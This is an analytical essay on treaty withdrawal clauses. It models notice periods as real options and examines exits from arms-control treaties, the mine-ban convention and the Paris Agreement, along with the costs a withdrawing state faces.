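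q and V are judgements, not market prices. A bank that values an option on a share can look up what the share costs today and how much its price has moved. No market quotes the chance that a country will need a nuclear weapon, and a defence ministry and a finance ministry in the same government may give very different answers. The value of d is hardly easier to establish. The calculation is therefore better at comparing treaty terms than at putting a figure on any one treaty. That a twelve-month notice period with a ban on rebuilding delays the state as long as twenty-four months without one, for instance, depends only on N and R.

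### The other parties' right to leave

Every other party has the same right, and a state that signs is exposed to their exits as well as free to make its own. Suppose a rival could rebuild in six months and the state would need twelve, and that both may start on the day the rival gives notice. The state's exposure is the time during which the rival has the capability and the state does not:

max(12, N) − max(6, N).

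With three months' notice, the exposure is six months (12 − 6). With nine months' notice it is three months, and with twelve it disappears, because the rival must wait for its notice to expire while the state catches up.

Longer notice thus reduces the value of a state's own option and protects it from the options of others, though not equally. If the rest of the worked example applies to both countries, increasing notice from three months to twelve leaves the slower state's option at 5.9 and cuts the faster state's from 8.7 to 5.9. Beyond twelve months, both options lose value and the slower state gains no further protection. The slower state would therefore prefer a notice period equal to its own rebuilding time. The faster state would prefer six months or less, which would not reduce the value of its option.

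Exposure can be measured on the same scale as the surrendered value. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival leaves, and the slower state loses 5 for each month it lacks what the rival has. Its expected loss is then 3 with three months' notice and zero with twelve. In this example, the slower state gains 3 by accepting twelve months' notice instead of three. It would lose about 4.2 if the notice period were extended from twelve months to twenty-four.

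The result changes if the treaty bans rebuilding during the notice period. The rival then has the capability after N + 6 months and the state after N + 12, so the gap is six months regardless of N. The state gets a longer warning, which it can use for diplomacy or to arrange help from allies, but the rival keeps its whole head start.

The example also assumes that the state reacts on the day its rival gives notice. If it takes two months to decide and must then serve its own notice, a twelve-month notice period leaves it two months behind. A longer period does not help, because both states must wait longer. A treaty could solve this by releasing every party on the day the first notice expires. With that rule, fourteen months' notice would close the gap. None of this protects a state from covert breach, since a rival that starts secretly can finish before it gives notice, or never give notice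 at all.

### Waiting for more information

The formula for G treats the need as a single event, after which the state knows exactly what the capability is worth. In practice, a government watches a threat grow or fade and can choose when to act. In the field of real options, economists have studied this problem for firms that must pay to open or close a business while prices change unpredictably.

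Uncertainty makes the right to leave more valuable. Suppose that when the need arises, V turns out to be either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and the state learns which before it decides whether to leave. The average is still 100 and F is still 16. If V is 150, leaving brings 64.1 after the delay and the costs. If V is 50, the state stays in and avoids a loss. The option is therefore worth 6.4 instead of 5.9.

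The chance to learn more is also a reason to delay. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) treated an idle firm and an active one as options on each other, since each can turn into the other at a cost. He found that an idle firm should start only when the price is some way above the level that would cover its running cost and the interest on its starting cost. An active firm should continue until the price is some way below the level at which stopping would seem worthwhile. Between the two prices the firm carries on as it is, so a temporary shock can have a lasting effect, which economists call hysteresis.

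*Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) gives figures for a firm with a running cost of 20 a year, a cost of 144 each time it starts or stops, and an interest rate of 5 per cent. If prices never changed, the firm would start at a price of 27.2 and stop at 12.8. If prices vary a little (a volatility of 5 per cent), it should start at 31.9 and stop at 10.9. At a volatility of 20 per cent, it should start at 48.8 and stop at 7.5. If starting and stopping cost only 1 each and volatility is low, it should still wait for 21.2 to start and 18.9 to stop, although the interest on each of those costs is only 0.05 a year.

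For a treaty member, leaving and rebuilding corresponds to starting up. The state should tolerate a danger somewhat greater than the level at which leaving just becomes worthwhile, because the danger may pass and the state cannot recover K and X. The simple formula therefore overstates how readily members leave and understates what the right is worth to them. It also follows that a state that has left may not return when the danger falls back to its earlier level.

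Sødal reports a 1993 result by Ekern that a firm able to switch only a limited number of times should require a higher price to start when it has fewer switches left. Similarly, a government that expects not to be readmitted should need a stronger reason to leave than one that could easily rejoin.

These results assume that the firm knows its project will work. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied research projects with uncertain outcomes and found that a firm may abandon a project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while the project still has a positive expected profit. The risk of failure also lowers the value of the option to resume. If the rebuilt programme in the example had a one-in-four chance of failing after the state had paid all the costs, the option would be worth only 2.4, and the state would give up 13.6.

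### Freezing a programme or dismantling it

Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the entry and exit model to cover mothballing, which means keeping a plant idle but in working order, and applied it to ships. In Sødal's account of the model, an owner builds a ship when the freight rate is high, lays it up when the rate falls far enough, and scraps it if the rate falls further still. He returns a laid-up ship to service at a lower rate than the one that justified building it. A laid-up ship costs money to maintain, so mothballing makes sense only if maintenance is cheap enough compared with running the ship and with stopping and restarting it. If so, the rates at which the owner lays up and restarts the ship do not depend on the cost of building or scrapping it.

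If a treaty freezes a programme instead of requiring the state to dismantle it, the state can restart in response to a smaller danger, because it has already paid for construction. Suppose the state in the worked example could restart a frozen programme in two months at a cost of 22. The three-month notice period is longer than the restart, so the effective delay would be three months. The option would be worth about 11.9, and the state would give up only 4.1, compared with 10.1 if it had dismantled everything. It would therefore be willing to spend up to about 6 on maintaining the frozen programme. North Korea was in this position in the 1990s, with a sealed reprocessing plant and an idle reactor.

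Sødal also assumes that construction takes time, so the owner learns what the market is like only when the ship is ready, and may then run it, lay it up or scrap it at once. Similarly, a state that is allowed to rebuild during its notice period can prepare everything the treaty permits, reassess just before the notice expires, and stay in the treaty with much of the work done.

### Giving notice as a precaution

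In Dixit's model, a firm can start producing as soon as it decides to, so it loses little by waiting for a high price. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange (1996) added a fixed lag between the decision and the first revenue, which weakens the case for waiting. If starting takes six years, a firm that waits for a high price may miss years of high prices while it builds. Starting early protects it against that loss, and if the price collapses in the meantime, it can still close when the lag ends.

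In Sødal's version of their example, a six-year lag removes almost the whole premium for waiting. A firm that faced no uncertainty would start at a price of 1.025. With considerable uncertainty (a variance of 0.1 a year), a firm that can start at once should wait for 1.586, but a firm with the lag should start at 1.112. At a variance of 0.5, the prices are 2.221 without the lag and 1.031 with it.

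Bar-Ilan and Strange had claimed more. In their calculations, the starting price fell to 0.960 at an ordinary variance of 0.016, below the level for a firm that faced no uncertainty. Sødal found that they had confused the volatility of the price with its standard deviation after the lag, an error that affected all their numerical results. They already knew of the error and had proposed a correction. With the error fixed, the starting price in this example never drops below 1.025. At their variance of 0.016, the lag would have to exceed twelve years for that to happen. Their reasoning still holds, but uncertainty speeds up investment less readily than they thought.

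In later models, the length of the lag determines how uncertainty affects investment. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short, but that when the lag is long enough, investment first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that if the lag passes a certain threshold and the discount rate is zero, the firm should invest at the same time and on the same scale as it would without uncertainty. Treaty delays are much shorter than six years, but the effect of a lag depends on how much the situation can change during it, and in a security crisis the situation can change a great deal within months.

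A state can respond to the lag by giving notice before it is sure it wants to leave. Suppose rebuilding takes twelve months, the treaty forbids it during a three-month notice period, and the state gets a warning three months before the need arises. If it waits for the need before giving notice, the effective delay is fifteen months. If it gives notice at the warning, the notice period has ended when the need arises, and only the twelve months of rebuilding remain. The capability is then worth 6.1 more when it arrives. If the warning proves false, the state can revoke its notice under the default rules of treaty law and suffers only the harm done by the notice. When half of all warnings are correct, early notice is worthwhile if the harm from a false alarm is less than 6.1. When only a quarter are correct, that harm must be less than about 2.

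If the notice period and the warning are both twelve months, early notice adds 21.2 to the value of the capability. If half the warnings are right, giving early notice is worthwhile unless a false alarm loses the state more than 21.2. Lengthening the notice period therefore gives members a reason to announce withdrawal sooner and on weaker evidence. The other parties get more warning of real departures but also more false alarms, and may find it hard to tell them apart.

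*Entry and exit decision problem with implementation delay* models a situation close to that of a state that can revoke its notice. It includes a delay between deciding to start or stop and doing so, modelled on a Parisian option, which takes effect only after a price has stayed beyond a set level continuously for a set time. If the price crosses back, the count restarts from zero, as a notice period would if a state revoked its notice and later gave a new one. When North Korea claimed in 2003 that it had only one day left to serve, it assumed instead that the count pauses. In the paper's model, more uncertainty hastens both the decision to start and the decision to stop.

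### What notice gives the other side

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on how the other parties use the notice. A well-studied case of required notice in corporate finance is the convertible bond, a loan that its holder may exchange for shares in the borrowing company. The company can often "call" the bond, or pay it off early at a set price. Butler (2002), in *Revisiting Optimal Call Policy for Convertibles*, points out that it must usually give about thirty days' notice first, and that this gives the bondholders a thirty-day put option, a right to sell at a fixed price. They take the cash if the share price falls during the month and the shares if it rises.

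In *Optimal Policies of Call with Notice Period Requirement*, Dai and Kwok work out when a company should call if notice gives the holder an option of this kind. They cite earlier work which found that the share price at which the company should call may rise considerably as the notice period gets longer. In their own example, which concerns a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) on a share that pays no dividend, the effect depends on the warrant's remaining life. Without notice, the company should call when the share reaches 1.50. With a month's notice, it should call at about 1.44 if the warrant never expires, but this price rises without limit as the warrant's remaining life shortens towards one month. Once a month or less remains, the company should never call. Similarly, a member of a treaty that expires in ten months gains no earlier freedom by giving twelve months' notice.

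Notice periods also help explain why companies seemed to call their bonds too late. According to Dai and Kwok, earlier researchers had found companies calling only when the share price was 26 to 44 per cent higher than seemed sensible. Butler and Altintig (2005), in *Are they still called late?*, allowed for the notice period and found that the best time to call was when shares stood at a median of about 11 per cent above the conversion price. After they also allowed for other factors, the unexplained excess was less than 4 per cent. A government that has a grievance but gives no notice may similarly be allowing for what the other parties could do with the warning.

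Bondholders can only choose between cash and shares, but the other parties to a treaty can negotiate, prepare sanctions, start rebuilding or even attack, so the exit cost may rise with the length of notice. If every month of notice beyond the third added 1 to X in the worked example, twelve months' notice would raise the value the slower state surrenders from 10.1 to 11.9, even with rebuilding allowed.

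When it pays to be the first to invest, the risk that a rival will move first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it, as Mason and Weeds (2003) show in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a research race in which results arrive late. The competitors alternate between periods of declining investment and complete breaks, so a race to rebuild after a treaty fails need not run at a steady pace. Two members that each fear the other will leave first may both leave earlier than Dixit's model suggests. How much they would gain by leaving first depends partly on the notice period. With three months' notice, a state that can rebuild in six months gets the capability six months before one that needs twelve. With twelve months' notice and rebuilding allowed during that time, the faster state gets no lead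 over a rival that reacts at once, so it has less reason to move first.

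## How notice periods work in practice

Most notice periods that governments have agreed to are short compared with the time needed to build a warship or a missile defence. How much they delay a departing state depends on what it is allowed to do while it waits.

### Notice periods in nine treaties

The notice periods in this table come from the withdrawal article of each treaty. The Paris Agreement on climate change is included for comparison.

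| Treaty | Notice period | Supreme-interests test | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), Art. XXIII | 2 years | no | no exit before the end of 1936; one state's notice ends the treaty for all |
| NPT (1968), Art. X | 3 months | yes | statement of reasons, also to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Art. XIII | 3 months | yes | statement of reasons, also to the Security Council |
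| ABM Treaty (1972), Art. XV | 6 months | yes | statement of reasons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), Art. XV | 6 months | yes | statement of reasons |
| Mine-ban convention (1997), Art. 20 | 6 months | no | full explanation, also to the Security Council; no exit during armed conflict |
| New START (2010), Art. XIV | 3 months | yes | statement of reasons |
| Paris Agreement (2015), Art. 28 | 12 months | no | no notice in a party's first three years |
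| Nuclear ban treaty (2017), Art. 17 | 12 months | yes | statement of reasons; no exit during armed conflict |

Second-hand lists of these terms need checking. The appendix to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) is useful and covers seven of the nine treaties, but it wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months. Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty in December 1934, less than thirteen years after the treaty was signed, but the appendix places this at the end of a 24-year period.

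Arms-control treaties are unusual in requiring a state to give reasons for withdrawing. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that the large majority of exit clauses require no justification.

### Why some treaties require longer notice

The main study of notice periods is Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which uses a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that the most common notice periods in the sample were twelve months and six months. Finke calculates that four months would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed, so the NPT's three months is short by general standards.

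Their explanation starts from the problem a treaty has to solve. In an enforcement problem, each state gains by breaking the rules while the others keep them, as when one country goes on overfishing while its neighbours hold back. Sudden exit would let a state make the same gain lawfully. A long notice period reduces that gain, because the departing state must keep complying while the others prepare their response. By contrast, Koremenos points out in *The Continent of International Law* that states may argue over which technical standard to adopt, but once they have chosen one, nobody has a reason to depart from it.

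A government faces a commitment problem when it wants to bind itself or its successors to a policy that they may later be tempted to abandon. The usual remedy is a waiting period, an initial number of years in which no party may leave. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports that Koremenos, in her later book, found that enforcement problems go with longer notice periods and commitment problems with longer waiting periods.

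Arms control fits this account badly. A state that arms while its rivals hold back gains an advantage, so enforcement is clearly a problem, yet six of the seven arms-control treaties signed since 1968 require six months' notice or less. One likely reason is that a government will not agree to wait long when it thinks its survival is at stake. The comparison with the random sample is also rough, because most treaties in that sample have only two parties.

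Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, point out that the type of problem a treaty addresses does not explain why one government accepts different exit terms with different partners on the same subject. They coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, which protect one country's investors in the other, and measured how long each would bind a state that gave notice the day after ratification. When the country exporting capital was a democracy, treaties with less democratic importers bound both sides for longer. This effect did not appear when the exporter was an autocracy. Huikuri and Shim infer that democracies want an easy exit because their policies may change, but give it up when they need to bind a partner they do not trust. Negotiators of an arms treaty face the same trade-off, since one notice period has to serve both sides.

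### Whether withdrawal clauses attract members

If the right to leave makes a treaty safer to join, treaties with withdrawal clauses should attract more members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tested this on 619 environmental treaties. About 36 per cent stated no notice period, 34 per cent required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, and about 2 per cent required more. The paper used a network model in which each state decides, one treaty at a time, whether to sign, given what it and others have already signed. The model controlled for factors including the treaty's subject, enforcement provisions and existing popularity.

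In one version of a statistical model covering 2004 to 2014, a state's odds of signing a treaty were more than ten times as high if the treaty required over twelve months' notice as if it required exactly twelve. In a second version, they were 7.6 times as high. The odds were lower for treaties with no stated notice period than for those with twelve months, which supports the idea that a withdrawal clause works as insurance. But they were lowest for treaties with less than twelve months' notice, at only about a sixth of the odds for twelve-month treaties, based on the model's coefficients. If states mainly wanted a quick way out, the odds should have been highest for those treaties.

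The result for long notice is fragile. It rests on only about a dozen treaties (two per cent of 619), which may have attracted signatures for other reasons. In the model run on 1994 to 2004, long notice was associated with fewer signatures. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that long notice deters members, but it does not establish that long notice attracts them.

Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer clauses they already know. When a state had signed four treaties with a given notice period instead of one, its odds of signing another with the same period roughly doubled. The researchers suggest that the same officials advise on many treaties and are comfortable with terms they have approved before. This familiarity may help explain why the three-month notice period in the 1963 test ban treaty reappeared in the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New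 START, although the treaties cover very different programmes.

### From notice to resumed activity

The time between notice and resumed activity can be measured for several exits.

| Exit | Notice given | Free of the treaty | Activity resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Battleship *Yamato* laid down, 4 November 1937 |
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Work on interceptor site begins, 15 June 2002 |
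| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Missile test, 18 August 2019 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, mine-ban convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Lithuanian production planned for 2026 |
| Finland, mine-ban convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Production planned for 2026 |
| Poland, mine-ban convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Production planned for 2026 |

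#### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and a 1930 treaty postponed nearly all new battleships until the end of 1936. Neither treaty restricted design work, so Japan's naval architects spent the notice period designing the *Yamato* class, ships of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. They settled the final design in March 1937, after the treaties had lapsed, and the *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, almost seven years after Japan gave notice.

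The two-year notice period delayed Japan little, because Japan used it to design the ship. Construction took another four years and largely determined when the ship was ready.

The other parties used the warning well. Japan's notice ended the Washington treaty for everyone, so Britain and the United States became free to build on the same day as Japan, which protected them from a Japanese head start. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and the United States laid one down that October. All three entered service before the *Yamato*, but the shared date did not stop Japan from building a much larger ship. The British and American ships were smaller partly because the two countries had agreed new limits in 1936 that Japan refused to accept.

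#### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty prohibited a nationwide defence against long-range missiles but allowed research, as well as testing of fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. The United States could therefore develop much of its planned system while still a party to the treaty. Contractors were clearing land at Fort Greely in Alaska in the summer of 2001, months before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. In October the Pentagon postponed some tests that might have violated the treaty.

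In a statement that Finke quotes, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Work on the interceptor site at Fort Greely formally began two days after the treaty ended, so the notice period set the starting date. The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004, 31 months after notice. The notice period added at most six of those months, and probably fewer, because interceptor development continued throughout.

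#### The United States and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides could not produce or flight-test such missiles, but they could study and design them. The Pentagon began research on one such missile, conventionally armed, in 2017, saying the treaty permitted it.

In February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations at the same time, arguing that a Russian missile had violated the treaty. The next month the Pentagon said it would start making components, and acknowledged that the treaty would have prohibited this before the suspension. The suspension thus let the United States avoid part of the restraint that six months' notice was meant to impose.

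The United States waited for the treaty to end before it flight-tested a missile. Sixteen days later, it fired a version of the Tomahawk, an existing naval cruise missile, from a launcher on the ground. The quick test is weak evidence of how soon the United States had a usable weapon. The army received its first battery of launchers for such missiles in late 2022, nearly four years after notice, and the notice period can explain no more than six months of that delay.

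Suspension has let other states stop complying without giving notice. Finke recounts that Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, alleging American non-compliance. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty in response to another party's material breach, but the state makes that accusation itself, and often no authority rules on it in time. A strict notice period protects the other parties less if a state can gain much the same freedom by accusing one of them of a breach.

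#### European states and the mine-ban convention

The mine-ban convention allows less preparation because it prohibits developing anti-personnel mines as well as producing, stockpiling and using them. But it permits anti-vehicle mines, so a company that makes those can keep staff, machinery and suppliers that would also be useful for making anti-personnel mines.

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, citing the threat from Russia. Finland announced its own plans two weeks later. The governments then needed parliamentary approval. Helfer notes, for example, that Estonia's constitution gives parliament the power to denounce treaties that impose military obligations. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect just over nine months after the ministers' recommendation and Poland's after eleven, because domestic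 approval added between three and five months to the six-month notice period. The effective delay after a decision to leave therefore depends on a state's constitution as well as the treaty.

Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012, and Poland destroyed about as many, mostly before it ratified that year, so neither had a stockpile to use when it withdrew. Finnish and Lithuanian officials said in mid-2025 that they expected domestic production to begin in 2026, and Poland announced similar plans that December. Rebuilding stockpiles would take longer. But a mine is a simple weapon compared with a battleship or an interceptor. If a factory can produce useful numbers within months, the six months' notice and the time parliament takes may account for most of the delay.

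### Revoking a notice

Several states have revoked notices of withdrawal, as Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows. Helfer cites South Africa and the Gambia, which both gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court but later revoked it. Burundi gave notice at about the same time and did leave. South Africa revoked its notice in March 2017, about seven months before the one-year notice period would have ended, after a court ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval first. In the Gambia, a new president reversed his predecessor's decision. In both countries, the notice period gave domestic institutions time to stop an exit that other governments had no power to prevent.

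A treaty may set its own rule on whether a state can revoke its notice of withdrawal, and the lack of a rule can lead to disputes. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union gives a departing member two years to negotiate its exit but does not mention revocation. After Britain gave notice in 2017, lawyers disagreed about whether it could revoke that notice without the other members' consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that it could, as long as it had not yet left.

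If a state can freely revoke its withdrawal notice, it can threaten to leave, win concessions and stay, then do the same a year later. Making the state serve a full new notice period each time, as North Korea refused to do in 2003, ensures that the other parties get advance warning but does not prevent repeated threats. Negotiators could require a state that revokes its notice to wait a year or two before giving another. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also make an undecided government less willing to revoke.

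### Clauses that block exit during war

Under the mine-ban convention and the nuclear ban treaty, a state that is engaged in an armed conflict when its notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. Helfer describes similar terms in humanitarian law conventions, which regulate the conduct of war. These terms exist because many of the rules matter most in war and would protect few people if a government could drop them when fighting began.

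If a clause prevents withdrawal from taking effect during a war, the option to resume the programme is worthless once war has started, however quickly the state could rebuild. The state can use the option only if it withdraws beforehand, which gives it a strong reason to leave early.

The worked example shows how strong the incentive to give notice early can be. Suppose that rebuilding takes twelve months, that the treaty forbids it during a three-month notice period, and that the state gets three months' warning of the need. Under an ordinary clause, a state that gives notice as soon as it is warned, rather than waiting until the need arises, gains 6.1 if the warning is correct. If the need is a war and the treaty blocks wartime exit, a state that waits gains nothing, so the advantage of early notice rises to 29.4. In that case, if half of all warnings are correct, the state should give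 early notice unless doing so on a false alarm would harm it by more than 29.4. With twelve months' notice, as in the nuclear ban treaty, a three-month warning would come too late to help.

The five European states that left the mine-ban convention in 2025 and 2026 were at peace when they did so. Ukraine was already at war, so its withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. Other parties objected that the convention does not allow this. A clause that blocks wartime withdrawal may therefore push a state at war towards suspension, unless the treaty also forbids suspension. Even then, the other parties can do little to enforce the ban.

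The clauses also apply to more wars than their drafters may have had in mind. Neither treaty requires the conflict to threaten the state's survival or involve the prohibited weapon. A country with troops in a long overseas campaign could be unable to leave the treaty for years, even if the campaign has nothing to do with its reasons for wanting to withdraw.

### Notice that outlasts a government

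In a democracy, a long enough notice period can give voters a say before an exit takes effect. President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement had been in force for only seven months, so the United States could not give notice until November 2019. Its exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election to Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin. Huikuri and Shim calculate that the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days, and conclude that the exit clause largely removed the effect of the withdrawal.

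The notice period for leaving the Paris Agreement kept the United States a legal member but did less to constrain its policy. The agreement lets each government set its own emissions target and does not penalise one that misses it. The Trump administration could therefore reverse domestic climate rules while the United States was still a party. A treaty with specific, verified limits would restrain a departing government more during the notice period.

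The notice period for leaving the Paris Agreement was slightly too short for Biden to revoke the US notice. The withdrawal took effect eleven weeks before he took office, so he had to apply to rejoin, which took thirty days. Rejoining was easy because the agreement admits any member of its parent treaty, the UN climate convention. In an arms treaty, the other parties might want new terms, or might already have started building weapons.

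A state could also leave the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the climate convention, which Helfer points out counts as leaving both. The convention had been in force since 1994, so its own three-year waiting period had long passed, and the United States could have been out of both by mid-2018. Trump did not do this in his first term, but negotiators who want a notice period to outlast a government have to check every way a state can leave.

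Most of the 41 months between Trump's announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement and its first exit came from the waiting period, which delays withdrawal only in a country's first years as a party. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States had been back in the agreement for almost four years and could give notice at once. The second exit took effect in January 2026, with three years of his term left.

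## What leaving costs a state

The worked example used a single number, X, for the exit cost. In practice, this cost consists of several losses, and other governments decide on most of them only after a state has announced that it will leave. X includes only losses the state would have avoided by staying. Existing sanctions, for instance, count only if leaving makes them harsher or longer.

### Five kinds of exit cost

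A state that leaves a treaty loses the rights that came with membership. If it leaves the NPT, it loses its claim under Article IV to share in peaceful nuclear trade. Its safeguards agreement also lapses, and the treaty forbids the remaining members to supply it with nuclear material without safeguards, so imports must stop unless it accepts new inspections. That would matter to Iran, whose power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium, but hardly at all to a country without reactors. Leaving a treaty between two states also frees the other state from its obligations, but when a state leaves the NPT, its neighbours remain bound.

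Suppliers may also demand the return of material and equipment. The NPT doesn't require this, so the duty exists only if it is in a supply agreement, and a supplier can't easily enforce it if the government refuses. Some states also have little to return. George Bunn and John Rhinelander, in a 2005 article for the Arms Control Association, point out that North Korea copied its plutonium-producing reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it largely from its own mines. When a state does return equipment, the loss mainly makes rebuilding slower and more expensive, which the worked example counts separately from X.

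The NPT prescribes no sanctions for withdrawal, so any sanctions depend on what other states decide afterwards. The Security Council can impose them if it finds a threat to the peace and no permanent member vetoes them. Governments can also impose their own, alone or in groups, but the departing state may still trade with countries that have not imposed sanctions.

Leaving can damage a state's relations on unrelated matters too. Other governments may refuse it a trade deal or a seat on a committee because they trust its promises less or are angry. No treaty provides for such refusals, and no institution has to approve them.

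The most serious risk for a state that leaves the NPT is military attack. The treaty does not authorise force against a member that leaves, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A rival may attack anyway, especially if it expects the departing state to have a weapon within a year or two.

### Why an uncertain penalty deters less

A state considering leaving has to guess which of these costs it will bear. In the worked example, sanctions certain to cost the state 40 would keep it in the treaty, because they exceed the threshold of about 39. If the state sees only a one-in-four chance that other governments will impose them, their expected cost is 10, and the option keeps its value of 5.9.

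Threatening harsher sanctions helps less than one might expect. If the sanctions would cost the state 80 and the chance is still one in four, the option's value falls to 3.9. But the state can give notice, watch the reaction, and revoke its notice if the other states turn out to be serious about imposing them. If it learns this before spending much on rebuilding, it avoids the sanctions, and the option is again worth about 5.9, less any harm from the notice itself.

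Other governments also have reasons not to carry out their threats to punish a state that leaves. Punishment cannot undo the exit, though it may discourage other states from leaving. Sanctions reduce trade for the countries that impose them, and each would prefer the others to bear that loss.

### How other members react

Researchers have measured the damage withdrawal does to relations across many treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses the United Nations' public treaty register to study 2,579 multilateral agreements from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these agreements 74,255 times and left unilaterally, while other members remained bound, only 572 times. Because one exit can prompt others, Schmidt concentrated on the 222 that came first.

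For each exit, Schmidt matched each member of the treaty with states outside it that had cooperated with the departing state to a similar degree over the previous four years and resembled the member in trade, power and level of democracy. Schmidt measured cooperation by counting the treaties a state joined each year to which the departing state already belonged. If leaving damages relations mainly with the states left behind, members should join fewer of these treaties than the matched outsiders do.

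Over the seven years from a state's exit, the treaty's remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties involving that state, relative to outsiders. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, which counts against the theory that leaving gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. Cooperation had not generally declined before the exits were announced, so they were probably not just a result of relations that were already failing.

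The average treaty in the study had about 25 members. Schmidt calculates that over seven years these members would have ratified treaties 368 times without the exit, but did so only about 339 times. The difference of 29 is slightly more than one ratification per member. Some of the unratified treaties may have mattered a great deal, but a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to stay in an arms treaty to avoid a loss of this size.

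Leaving an economic or security agreement reduced cooperation in other fields, while leaving an environmental or human rights agreement had a weaker effect outside its own field. The spillover shrank when Schmidt excluded treaties that belonged to both groups. Members also reacted more strongly when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when it was the founding charter of an international organisation. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so these results are weak evidence about arms control in particular.

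Schmidt added a case study of France, which in 1966 left the NATO agreement on allied forces stationed in member countries. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms from France in later negotiations. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until Charles de Gaulle died in 1970, and cooperation returned to its earlier level by 1972. That recovery may be unusual, since a change of leader made little difference in the larger sample.

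The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his government would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Outsiders may reward a state for leaving a treaty when its exit divides their rivals. A study of treaty members' reactions does not measure that gain.

### Why few states leave

States left unilaterally about once for every 130 ratifications. This low rate does not show that leaving has serious downsides for a state. Many treaties require little more than states were already doing, so no one gains by leaving. A state that dislikes a rule can also ignore it without giving notice, and Schmidt notes that the register does not record such cases. Other states get what they want by threatening to leave, and then stay. A state may also never need the capability. In the worked example, the chance of needing it is one in five, so four out of five such states would remain in the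 treaty even if leaving had no downsides.

Estimates based on actual withdrawals may understate the cost of leaving. Governments that expect severe consequences mostly stay, so the ones that leave tend to have less to lose or stronger reasons to go. Schmidt's 7.9 per cent describes the states that left. A state that relies on allies for its defence and on imports for its reactor fuel might suffer far more if it left the NPT.

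### Power and the threat to leave

Withdrawing from the same treaty can do little harm to one state and ruin another. A large economy can withstand sanctions that would cripple a small one, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any resolution against itself. Other governments may also need a powerful state's money or markets too much to punish it.

Helfer shows how states use withdrawal as leverage in bargaining. When the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, it put pressure on both bodies by taking away funding and support. The Soviet Union and its allies had also temporarily left those two organisations and the World Health Organization in the 1950s. The United States and the European Communities went further at the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks. They withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing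 countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept its agreements as a single package. Developing countries then had to accept many obligations that favoured American and European interests or lose their treaty ties to the two largest markets.

A smaller state can gain leverage if it has an alternative to the treaty. Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992, set up a rival body with other countries that favoured whaling, and rejoined the convention ten years later.

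In a 2010 article on power, exit costs and renegotiation, Timothy Meyer argued that a state that expects to become more powerful loses future bargaining power if it accepts treaty terms that make leaving harder, because those terms weaken its later threats to leave unless the others agree to a better deal. By the same reasoning, a state that expects to decline should want leaving to be hard, because it may never get such good terms again. Two governments could therefore agree on every limit in an arms treaty and still disagree about the withdrawal clause.

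Schmidt's result for major powers shows that even powerful states lose something by leaving a treaty. A powerful state's threat to leave can succeed only if the other parties believe that it would rather leave than accept the present terms, and that it will stay if they improve them. They must also stand to lose something if it leaves.

### Proposals to make leaving the NPT more expensive

North Korea faced few penalties for leaving the treaty in 2003 until it tested a bomb, and several governments wanted any other state considering withdrawal to expect heavier ones. They made proposals in 2004 at a preparatory meeting for the 2005 review conference. Bunn and Rhinelander describe the German and French proposals.

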